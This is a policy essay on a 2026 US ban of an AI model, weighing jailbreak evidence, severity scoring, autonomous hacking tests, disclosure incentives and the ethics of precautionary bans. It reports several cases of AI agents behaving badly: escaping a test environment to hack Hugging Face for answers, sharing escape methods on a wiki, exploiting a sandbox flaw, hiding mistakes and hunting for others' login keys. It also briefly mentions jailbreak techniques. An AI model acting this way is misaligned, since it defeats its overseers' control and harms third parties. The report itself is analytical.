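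Two days after the order, 54 security professionals signed a letter asking the government to lift it, and more than one hundred had eventually signed. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) lists Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, among the signatories. They argued that any good coding assistant can identify insecure code. But if Moussouris was the only outsider who had read the paper, the signatories could not check its findings. Their letter is good evidence of what coding assistants can generally do, but it adds little to her account of what Amazon found. William Wright, who runs the security firm Closed Door Security and did not sign, thought the government's reaction suggested that the worries about jailbreaks were real, but he still considered the ban the wrong response.

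The evidence on the government's side is mostly second-hand. CNAS reported that officials had heard of jailbreaks by several companies besides Amazon, and that the administration called its source a "highly credible trusted partner". Resilient Cyber reports that a well-known jailbreaker, "Pliny the Liberator", claimed to have got past Fable's safeguards with unusual characters and fictional stories. Any of these findings could be more serious than Amazon's. But officials have not published prompts, outputs or comparisons with other models to rebut Anthropic's retests, and two weeks after the order CNAS still described the severity as contested. On the public evidence, Amazon's report justified more tests on Fable but was not a strong reason to withdraw it.

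### A score for jailbreaks

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale is meant to make such disputes easier to settle. Assessors score a jailbreak on four measures and add up the scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below.

Suppose someone posts a one-paragraph jailbreak on a public forum. When users paste it in front of a request, the model finds flaws that no other tool can find and writes working attacks on them, usually on the first try. This jailbreak would get the highest score on every measure.

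| Measure | What assessors judge | Why the invented case scores highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | No other tool can find these flaws |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | It works on any request |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the technique into a working attack | The user only has to paste a paragraph |
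| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | It is already public |

The result is CJS-4. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic gives the same rating to a similar example of its own. If free scanners could find the same flaws and produce the same attacks, the capability gain would be zero. That would automatically make the rating CJS-0, even though the paragraph would be as public and easy to use as before. Assessors may raise a calculated level if it seems to understate the risk, for instance because no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it.

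If Anthropic's retests are right, Amazon's technique also provides no capability gain and rates CJS-0. The rating therefore depends almost entirely on who decides what other tools can do, and under Anthropic's draft that could be the company whose model is being rated. The newsletter Resilient Cyber objects that companies will lack credibility if they control the scale used to judge their own models. It also objects that the four measures don't capture how much more serious the same jailbreak is in a model that can operate a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. The newsletter's author helped found a competing scale, but both objections are sound.

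CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, and judge how widely it works, how dangerous its output is and how many people could use it. They would also judge its depth, meaning whether it works only for a single answer or throughout a long task. Anthropic's draft does not score depth separately. Depth would have mattered for Fable, because the UK institute had extended its jailbreak from single exchanges to longer tasks. In June, a process like this would have given the government its own comparison to set against Anthropic's.

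### Measuring the model directly

A direct test can add a lot to a developer's warning, as it did after OpenAI warned in September that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute published results for GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 1 December. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the test network, Zero Energy, as the institute's hardest so far. The designers had left a weak route for the model to find in the institute's earlier simulations, but they left none in this one.

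Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes tests on Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. Each model started on a machine with access to the network but no login details. It was told to take administrative control of the Windows systems in the research division and received no further human help.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
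| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The result is informative because GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed. Zero Energy separated stronger models from a weaker one, which the tasks in Amazon's report did not do. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's "critical" rating, so in this case an outside test backed up a developer's warning about capability.

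Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and no security staff were watching the network. It had also disabled a Windows feature that protects login details, because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's configuration let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, which gave the models less to navigate but also fewer ways in.

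Other conditions may have held the models back. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that they had no internet access and that the institute regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". The institute also says that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. Better supporting software might have helped too. Constantin's *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (2026) describes a test by the consulting firm Booz Allen in which only Claude Mythos broke into a live network, until a cheap harness, the software that runs a model and manages its steps, let other models catch up. A model that fails a test may therefore still be dangerous with better tools.

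Direct tests can also show the size of an advance, which a label such as "critical" cannot. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports another outside evaluation, which included finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category.

None of these results shows how dangerous Astra is in the form that customers use. OpenAI says that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but about one request in twelve still gets past the model's own refusals, and a patient attacker can try many times. The figure doesn't cover OpenAI's other defences, which include monitoring. It is also OpenAI's own figure, and it concerns the safeguards that the UK institute had switched off.

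To decide whether to withdraw a model from the public, a government would need to repeat the institute's kind of test with the safeguards on and skilled people trying to get past them. This need not take long once the test network exists. The institute took five months to build Zero Energy, but it took four days, from 10 to 13 November, to test GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

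## Would such bans make developers hide risks?

Officials testing a dangerous model need to know where to look, and the developer can usually tell them. But if a candid warning makes a ban more likely, the developer has a reason to word it vaguely or withhold it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published serious warnings about their models since June 2026, so fear of a ban has not silenced them. However, OpenAI did not disclose one embarrassing incident until outsiders found it. The fines in state disclosure laws are also far too small to outweigh what a developer would lose from a ban.

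### What a warning costs the company that gives it

Economists have studied a similar problem in law enforcement. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models what happens when people can report their own harmful acts to an authority that catches only some offenders. Suppose a company that spills chemicals has a 10% chance of being caught and fined $1 million. Its expected fine if it stays silent is $100,000, so it will report the spill if the fine for reporting is slightly lower. Deterrence barely weakens, because the company still expects to pay about $100,000 for a spill. The state saves the expense of catching the company, and the company faces a certain fine instead of an uncertain one.

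The theoretical model concerns harm that someone has already caused, whereas a developer that warns about its AI model may have broken no law. Officials may also ban the AI model purely to protect the public, not to punish the developer for its speech, which would be unconstitutional. But the ban costs the developer the same amount of money whatever the officials' motive, so the developer still has to consider whether a warning would leave it worse off than staying silent.

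In a hypothetical example, a ban would cost a developer $500 million. The developer thinks the chance of a ban is 20% if it warns that its model is dangerous and 5% if it stays silent. The expected cost of a ban is $100 million after a warning and $25 million after silence, a difference of $75 million. Warning also brings $40 million in benefits, such as customers' trust and a better defence if someone later sues. The developer expects to be $35 million worse off if it warns, so it stays silent.

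The table shows how four separate changes would reverse that choice.

| Change | Net cost of warning, after $40 million in benefits | Cost of silence | What the firm does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $60 million | $25 million | Stays silent |
| The chance of a ban after a warning falls to 10% | $10 million | $25 million | Warns |
| Concealment carries a 30% chance of a $200 million fine | $60 million | $85 million | Warns |
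| Government tests raise the chance of a ban after silence to 15% | $60 million | $75 million | Warns |
| A ban after a warning is shorter and costs only $200 million | $0 | $25 million | Warns |

Halving the chance of a ban after a warning cuts the extra cost of warning from $75 million to $25 million, which is less than the benefits of warning. The fine instead adds $60 million to the expected cost of staying silent. Any fine above about $117 million would be enough if the chance of paying it stayed at 30%. Government tests can also reveal dangers the developer doesn't know about.

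A real developer cannot estimate these numbers with any confidence, because the Commerce Department had published no criteria for the June directive. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, a forum post written while Fable was offline, complained that companies had no clear guidance on what they could release or even use internally. A nervous company might greatly overestimate how much a frank warning raises the chance of a ban.

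Developers also have options between full disclosure and silence. They can attach the same "we cannot rule this out" warning to every model, which gives officials very little information, or they can run fewer tests. Fines for concealment make testing less attractive, because a company that never looked for a danger has nothing to conceal. Such fines therefore work well only if the law also requires testing.

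### How other fields protect people who report

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. Flying's *ASRS* explains that the industry had no common way to share such warnings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975.

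The FAA also punishes pilots who break its rules, so pilots had a reason not to report problems to it. The FAA (2021) says it decided that more information would come in if the space agency NASA received the reports instead. NASA took over in April 1976. NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* calls the agency a "disinterested intermediary", and NASA removes identifying details from the reports.

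A pilot who reports accidentally breaking an aviation rule can avoid the penalty. The conditions include reporting within 10 days and having no violation on record from the previous five years (NASA, 2021). The immunity does not cover crimes, accidents, or pilots whose reports show a lack of competence.

The number of reports to NASA is a poor measure of how safe flying is, because people choose whether to file them. *Get Out of Jail Free*, a Ready for Takeoff podcast page for pilots, notes that NASA cautions against using the reports for statistics.

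Denmark provides better evidence that protection encourages reporting. In 2001 its parliament passed a law that let air traffic controllers report their mistakes confidentially and without penalty. The Global Aviation Information Network, an industry safety group, wrote in *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) that the Danish air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before.

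American product-safety law protects companies less but requires them to report. A manufacturer that learns its product may be seriously hazardous must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours. The commission's rules let the company deny in the same report that the product is defective, so reporting is not an admission of fault. But the commission can still seek a recall, and customers can still sue. Companies also face fines of up to about $17 million for a related series of failures to report, so it is hard to tell how much the right to deny a defect encourages reporting. Despite this protection, some companies have reported late and paid large fines.

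American courts also protect companies that make repairs. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an injured person cannot use a later repair to prove that the company was negligent or the product defective. Without this rule, a company might leave a hazard in place for fear that fixing it would be used as evidence of fault. A court may still admit the repair for another purpose, such as proving that it was possible if the company disputes this. Many courts also admit the internal investigation that found the fault, so the rule gives less protection to companies that are frank about the cause. There is little evidence that the rule leads to more repairs, because companies have other good reasons to fix dangerous products.

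A similar rule for AI would stop officials from citing Anthropic's new classifier as proof that Fable's original safeguards were inadequate, but they could still cite Anthropic's published warnings.

### Telling the agency that can ban the model

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns that if disclosures to CAISI "can trigger enforcement, companies may stop sharing". The think tank therefore wants the thresholds for a government review not to depend on what companies volunteer.

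The June directive makes this worry concrete. CAISI and the export-control bureau are both in the Commerce Department, and when Congress asked who had analysed Fable's risks, the head of the bureau pointed to CAISI. A developer that reports a risk to CAISI is therefore in much the same position as a pilot who reported to the FAA in 1975, when the FAA also enforced the rules.

The Atlantic Council also proposes that the bureau should restrict a model only after a written finding by CAISI. This would improve the evidence behind a ban, but it would give developers even more reason to withhold information from CAISI. The two proposals are compatible only if CAISI tests every model above a public threshold, whatever the developer tells it. A company would then gain little by withholding information, as in the example where government tests raise the chance of a ban even when the developer stays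 silent.

Fear of a ban could also make developers wary of outside researchers, because Amazon's report set off the June directive. A developer can reduce the risk of a ban by inviting fewer people to attack its safeguards or by publishing less of what they find.

Export controls have threatened this sort of work before. In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among dozens of countries on arms and dual-use exports, added controls on "intrusion software". Katie Moussouris, the security expert who reviewed Amazon's paper, later served on the US expert group that renegotiated the controls. She writes on the site of her company, Luta Security, that the wording was broad enough to cover vulnerability disclosure, in which researchers tell software makers about flaws. Getting exemptions for defensive work took years.

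### Making disclosure compulsory

If disclosure is compulsory, a developer can no longer avoid a ban simply by saying nothing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days. According to the Cal OES page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, they must also send the agency summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. An analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly says that these summaries are confidential, so a developer need not fear bad publicity or its rivals' reaction, but the state government will still know about the danger.

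New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require published safety frameworks and give large developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum fine under SB 53 at $1 million per violation, and New York's is the same for a first violation. The invented developer above saved $35 million by staying silent, so it would stay silent even if it were sure to be fined $1 million. California's legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, which would also have been too small to deter it. A state investigation may frighten a company more than the fine does, though, because it can uncover internal documents and alarm customers.

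SB 53 also covers few incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from one of its internal tests and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They were trying to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Yet a state official told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm, and the law mostly leaves out incidents during evaluations. The public learned about the hack because OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

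Developers also write the frameworks that SB 53 requires them to follow. A company breaks the law if it skips a test it promised, but not if it never promised the test, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise less. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a dispute over whether OpenAI kept such a promise. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI said it would place each new model in a risk tier for four dangers, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had not published these tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had published assessments under a different framework, but the Midas Project says that framework does not assess loss of control.

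SB 53 prohibits false or misleading statements about risk but exempts those that a company made reasonably and in good faith. A developer can therefore warn of a risk early without being penalized if the warning turns out to be wrong.

Compulsory disclosure also depends on someone finding out when a company hides something, and its own staff are the most likely to know. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees who work on serious risks and report them to the authorities. Legislators removed contractors from this protection, so it doesn't cover outsiders hired to test a developer's models. Better protection would make concealment more likely to be discovered, and so less attractive to developers.

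### Could immunity protect a dangerous model?

Immunity for developers could be dangerous if it let a company disclose a flaw and keep selling the model. The aviation scheme avoids this by excusing mistakes but not incompetence, so the FAA can still ground a pilot who is unfit to fly. Similarly, a government could promise not to fine a developer or cancel its contracts because of what it discloses, but still stop a model that fails a test.

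That promise would solve only part of the problem. Fining a pilot for an honest mistake does little to protect passengers, so the FAA can waive the fine. But if an AI model really is dangerous, the ban that costs the company $500 million also protects the public, and officials cannot waive it without leaving the danger in place.

The Atlantic Council suggests that an emergency order should expire after 30 days unless the government renews it with new evidence, and that Congress should receive a written finding within 48 hours. These limits would make a developer more willing to warn of danger because it would lose less if its warning led to a mistaken ban. They would help much less with a model that deserves a long ban. The developer of such a model has the strongest motive to hide the danger, so the government has to rely on its own tests, large penalties and whistleblowers.

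### What developers have published since June 2026

Anthropic has continued to publish warnings. On 1 September it released a system card of about 210 pages for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In it, Anthropic reported the strongest overall hacking abilities of any model it had released. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a model acting against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that Mythos 5.1 had exploited a flaw in an outside tester's sandbox to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and said it was reporting it for transparency.

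Earlier, on 25 June, while the ban was in force, Anthropic (2026) changed its description of the same risk from "low" to "very low" in the summary of its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company logged the edit as a correction to match the body of the card, which makes it look less suspicious. It then raised the rating in September, the opposite of what one would expect if the ban had taught it to play down risks.

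The card's length does not show how candid it is. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, treats more than 200 pages as usual for Anthropic. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic’s system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the earlier card. The analysis also found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with others and whether test material had leaked into the training data.

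OpenAI warned about Astra's hacking abilities even after seeing the government take a rival's models offline. By late August it had also paused some internal work on the model, Fortune (2026) reported. In September it disclosed six more incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe models that tried to hide their mistakes and one that searched for other people's login keys. OpenAI also promised to publish straightforward future cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Employees can appeal to senior leaders if a manager decides against disclosure.

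The best evidence that developers hide risks is what OpenAI calls the "wiki incident". From 24 May, its agents posted thousands of messages on a nearly abandoned German wiki to share answers to their tasks and ways of escaping their test environments. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that visitors from OpenAI's own network began browsing the site on 21 June, nine days after the June directive, and that the posts stopped the next day. OpenAI acknowledged the episode only on 5 September, a day after outside researchers published their findings.

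None of these reports says that OpenAI feared a ban, though it may have. The company explained that it had treated such behaviour as a research matter to be covered in technical papers, not as a security breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* summarises a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the Hugging Face hack. Ordinary embarrassment would explain that. OpenAI had also been slow to disclose incidents before the June directive, since the earliest of the six it revealed in September dated from the previous October. Complaints about its risk assessments also predate the ban, and *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported a similar one in February.

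There is no clear case since June of a developer withholding a warning because it feared a ban, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed serious problems. Bans could still make developers less candid. The Hugging Face hack put OpenAI under pressure from investigators and the press, which could have outweighed any fear of a ban. OpenAI also kept some control over what came out. Mission Local reports that the company let outside investigators examine only 18 days of activity, and that they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. If a developer decides not to write a warning, outsiders will probably learn of that decision only through a leak.

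Some disclosure may also have moved out of public view, since Anthropic now shows officials its threat reports before publishing them, as it promised in June. The think tank CEPA argues that the ban turned voluntary pre-release review into required oversight. If so, officials may now learn more about dangerous models than before June, but the public can't check whether developers are telling it less.

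## When may a state stop a product before it has done harm?

The US government forced Fable 5 offline because of a risk, and officials pointed to no attack that anyone had carried out with it. Governments regularly act on risks, for example when they ground an aircraft type after finding a cracked part, and few people think they should wait for a crash. But almost any useful product could help someone do harm, so if the mere possibility of harm were enough to justify stopping a product, a government could stop nearly any of them.

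### People who never agreed to the risk

John Stuart Mill's harm principle, set out in *On Liberty* (1859), holds that society may restrain people against their will only to prevent harm to others. Fable's users have accepted Anthropic's terms, but a hospital has agreed to nothing if criminals use Fable to break into its network, so a ban meant to protect the hospital is not the kind of paternalism that Mill opposed. Mill also thought that a probability of damage can be enough for the state to act before any damage occurs.

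A risk of harm doesn't always justify a ban. John Stuart Mill thought the power to prevent crime was far easier to abuse than the power to punish it, because officials can fairly describe almost any legitimate freedom as making some crime easier. He argued that the state should prohibit poison if people bought it only to commit murder. But people also buy it for innocent and useful purposes, so a prohibition restricts honest buyers too, and Mill was more concerned about the buyer's liberty than the seller's. He objected even to requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, which would make poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses. He preferred warning labels and a register of each buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose, which would help investigators trace a poisoner while placing little burden on honest buyers.

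Fable already had rough equivalents of both in Anthropic's system card and its 30-day store of customers' data. But Mill's solution works less well for AI, because a register deters a poisoner who lives within reach of the police but not a foreign hacker using a false name. One attack on widely used software can also hurt far more people than a bottle of arsenic. These differences strengthen the case for going beyond a register, but stricter measures would still burden honest users.

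The harm principle does not settle who should judge the risk. If the state cannot stop a model, the developer alone decides what risks the hospital must bear, and it profits from the release. Two days before the June directive, Dario Amodei accepted in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that this was a problem. He compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He wanted a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration that could block or reverse a model's release. In earlier years he had favoured only disclosure rules, because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take and he feared that legislators would impose pointless requirements while missing the real risks. By June 2026 he thought the risks were "clearly here".

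Under Amodei's conditions for this power, a qualified third party, either a government agency or a private body that the government inspects, would first test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The government could block a model only if, in light of that assessment, it found an unacceptable risk in one of four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, or automated research that could speed up the other three. The law would also have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Amodei worried that it would be unsafe to entrust AI entirely to either companies or governments.

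Alongside the essay, Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed proposal, its Advanced AI Framework. Under one option, an agency could act if the developer's risk assessment or an independent evaluation found that a model "as deployed" posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards working. Anthropic therefore accepted that a developer's own warning could lead to a ban, but only if the warning concerned the model as customers use it. Its warning about Fable would not have qualified because it described the model without safeguards.

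Under the framework, lawmakers could also limit the agency in several ways. They could require it to sue before imposing any remedy, except for provisional orders against an imminent catastrophe. They could also forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. The second limit has a serious drawback, because if intelligence officers discovered a danger that the developer and the evaluator had both missed, the agency would have to wait until one of them agreed.

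Anthropic has a commercial interest in such rules. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, from the newsletter Out of Control, quotes David Sacks's accusation that the company uses fear to win regulation that damages start-ups. The accusation is less convincing for this proposal because the framework would cover only developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

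### Precaution and the risks of a ban

The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments adopted a weak form, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. In 1998, environmentalists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin adopted a strong form, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry on the activity.

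If governments applied the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle to AI, a developer would have to prove its model safe before releasing it. No guardrails block every harmful prompt, so this rule would prevent the release of every frontier model.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong precautionary principle would rule out stopping risky products as well as allowing them, because regulation creates risks of its own. Long testing protects patients from bad drugs but delays good drugs for people who need them. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Anyone who applied the strong principle consistently would have to reject both the new drug and the delay, so the principle gives no guidance. Sunstein thinks it seems to give guidance because people notice only some of the risks, usually the unfamiliar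 ones or those that come easily to mind.

A hacker using Fable is easier to imagine than a flaw that goes unfixed because Fable is offline. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes Firefox, gave figures for the second risk in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. Mythos Preview had found 271 bugs that the Firefox team fixed in a single release. By late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 bugs across 281 open-source projects, but the projects had patched only 97 of them. Krikorian concluded that people who maintain software desperately need such models. The backlog of unpatched bugs also suggests that many maintainers could do without a better bug-finder for a few weeks, though they would miss its help in writing the repairs.

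A ban might lead developers to remove useful abilities from their models to avoid another ban. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that security experts feared this and expected Chinese developers and state-backed hackers to keep similar tools. Defenders would then be worse off even after the government lifted the original ban.

The economist Tyler Cowen argued against the ban in The Free Press, where he disclosed that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board. He predicted that some countries would adopt AI more slowly and that others would turn to China or to open-weight models, which have no "kill switch", according to excerpts in Cafe Hayek's *Some Links* (2026). He conceded that the open models are typically worse than the best American ones, which gives countries a reason not to switch. In the Marginal Revolution post *Sometimes it is hard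 to solve for the equilibrium*, he doubted that any model is impossible to jailbreak, and therefore expected the same crisis to recur, with the companies and the government weaker each time. This is a good argument against a government that demands perfect safeguards, but it is less persuasive against one that acts only on jailbreaks that unlock something new and dangerous, because that government could ignore most jailbreaks.

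A short ban might make people safer by buying time, though Cowen also denied that such bans make anyone safer. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports an official's explanation that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within weeks. Krikorian, who called the shutdown reckless, agreed that export controls can buy time and that the time has some value. How much depends on what defenders do with it. The June directive also took Mythos 5 away for two weeks from vetted American organisations that could have used it to find the flaws in question.

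Sunstein accepts some precaution. He suggests matching the response to the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence telling the public, and still stronger evidence controls. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he accepts extra precautions when a harm might be catastrophic or impossible to undo. If officials do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, he thinks they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later.

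The government can, for the most part, still have a model switched off after release if it runs on the developer's own servers, but it loses that option once the developer publishes the weights. The argument for acting early is therefore much stronger before an open-weight release. It still has some force for a model like Fable, since switching the model off does not recover stolen secrets.

### Power without rules

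Some critics of the June directive would object to it even if the danger had been real. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree when someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. Even a slave with a kind master is unfree, and has to keep the master happy. Pettit calls this domination, and he thinks the state can avoid it if officials have to act in the interests of the people affected and those people can contest decisions.

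*Out of Control* compared the threat of another unexplained order to a sword of Damocles over every laboratory. A company under that threat has reason to stay on good terms with officials, whatever the merits of its model.

However, Pettit's argument also supports giving the state some power over developers. A company that can expose the public to a grave risk without answering to anyone has arbitrary power too. Abolishing the government's power to stop models would leave the company's power unchecked, so anyone who accepts Pettit's argument should want rules that bind both the government and the company.

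In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed eight ways a ruler can fail to make law, and the June directive resembles several of them. Fuller wanted rules to be general and public, but Lutnick wrote privately to one company, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained that he had published no criteria and given no notice. Fuller wanted rules that people can obey, but Anthropic could comply only by cutting off Americans whom the order did not cover. He also wanted officials to follow their own declared rules. On 2 June the president signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of frontier models, but ten days later his commerce secretary required a licence for two of them.

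An order to one company can be legitimate. When a food-safety agency recalls one brand of spinach, it applies a published standard, so other growers know what would get their own spinach recalled. Krikorian wanted something similar for AI models. He thought a proper shutdown needs a stated threshold, a written reason, a way to contest the decision and an independent check.

R Street also objected that any future administration could now use such orders without demonstrating actual harm. Requiring proof of actual harm is too strict, because nobody can demonstrate a harm that has not happened yet. Officials can still show evidence that harm is likely, and they can show it to a judge in private if publishing it would help attackers.

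The government's defenders can reply that Congress had given officials no better tool. Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, agrees in part. He wrote in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that without a federal AI law, the government can regulate AI companies effectively only through "ad hoc legal contortions". He considered it settled that the government, not companies, will determine which models are too dangerous, but he saw few constraints on how it does so. He also warned that leaving the problem unsolved will do increasing harm, possibly including cyberattacks. The lack of a suitable law might excuse an improvised order in an emergency, but it is a much weaker excuse for failing to explain the order, since Lutnick needed no new law to tell Anthropic in writing what was wrong with Fable.

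### Shutdown, vetted access or a deadline

Even under good rules, officials have to choose how severely to act. Courts in Germany, the European Union and many other places review such choices with a proportionality test. A judge first checks that the government has a legitimate aim, which punishing a critic would not be. The judge then considers three things:

- **Suitability:** whether the measure helps to achieve the aim at all.
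- **Necessity:** whether a milder measure would achieve the aim equally well.
- **Balance:** whether the benefit justifies the burden on everyone affected.

American courts rarely use the test in this form, but security experts asked the government for something similar in June. Alex Stamos and his co-signatories wrote in their *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* that any regulation should give developers time to fix flaws and go no further than safety requires.

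The table applies the test to a narrow jailbreak like the one Amazon reported.

| Measure | Suitability | Necessity | Balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full shutdown | Stops misuse of this model, but not of similar ones | Doubtful unless attackers could do serious harm before a repair | Poor if the jailbreak unlocks little that is new |
| Access for vetted users | Keeps out most anonymous attackers | Milder for approved users, but a ban for everyone else | Better if the list includes enough defenders |
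| Deadline to repair | Closes the known gap, but only after a delay | The mildest of the three | Good if little can go wrong before the deadline |

The case that a full shutdown is necessary is stronger than its critics usually admit. A shutdown fails on necessity only if a milder measure would protect people equally well, and a deadline for fixing the flaw leaves people exposed until it is fixed. If someone had posted a universal jailbreak that let anybody use Fable to attack hospitals, a shutdown would pass all three parts of the test. For a narrow jailbreak, the decision depends on balance, because a shutdown adds little protection and takes the model away from everyone who uses it.

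Vetted access is a stricter version of Mill's register. It suits Mythos 5, which Anthropic had offered only to selected partners. For a public model, it can shut out legitimate users, which was Mill's objection to requiring a doctor's certificate. A large bank can pass vetting, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software may not even apply. Vetting also lets officials favour some applicants. When Lutnick restored Mythos 5 on 26 June, he approved only US organisations, although many allied governments had been relying on Mythos to find flaws in critical systems, as Just Security noted.

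A deadline seems like the best response to the jailbreak Amazon found. Anthropic trained the new classifier and returned Fable to its customers within 18 days, so a three-week deadline might have produced the same fix without taking the model offline. Anthropic may have worked faster because it was losing money every day, but officials could have created similar pressure by ordering that the model go offline if the company missed the deadline. They could also have shortened the deadline if they found signs that attackers were using the jailbreak.

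If someone stole the model's weights, a deadline would not help. Shutting down Anthropic's service would end everyone else's access, but the thief could still run the model.

### When a ban is worth its cost

A simple calculation can make the balance more precise. Let p be the chance that the model leads to a serious harm if it stays available, and let H be the cost of that harm. A ban removes a share e of the risk, so it prevents an expected loss of p × e × H. If the ban costs C, it is worthwhile when p × e × H is greater than C, or:

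p > C / (e × H)

Suppose a ban costs $1 billion and the harm would cost $100 billion. If the ban removes half of the risk (e = 0.5), it is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 2%. If it removes only 5% of the risk because attackers can easily switch to another model, the chance of harm has to be above 20%. An official therefore cannot tell whether to ban a model by knowing only how dangerous it is. If a ban hinders defenders more than attackers, e is negative and no chance of harm is high enough to justify the ban.

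The chance of harm is also much lower than the chance that the model is dangerous, since most dangerous products never cause a catastrophe. In the earlier invented example, a developer's warning raised the chance that a model was dangerous to about 14%. If one dangerous model in ten leads to the $100 billion harm, the chance of harm is 1.4%, and the ban is not worthwhile even if it removes half of the risk. If the model then fails the independent test, the chance that it is dangerous rises to about 72% and the chance of harm to about 7%. The ban is then worthwhile if it removes half of the risk, but not if it removes 5%.

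On the same numbers, officials should leave the model alone if they can't test it. If they can, there is a roughly 15% chance that the model fails and they ban it, which would save about $2.6 billion more than the ban costs. The test is therefore worth about $390 million before anyone knows the result. This is a strong argument for testing quickly, but not necessarily for banning the model during the tests, because officials can usually test it while customers keep using it. Taking the model offline first makes sense only if the harm might happen within the few days the tests take.

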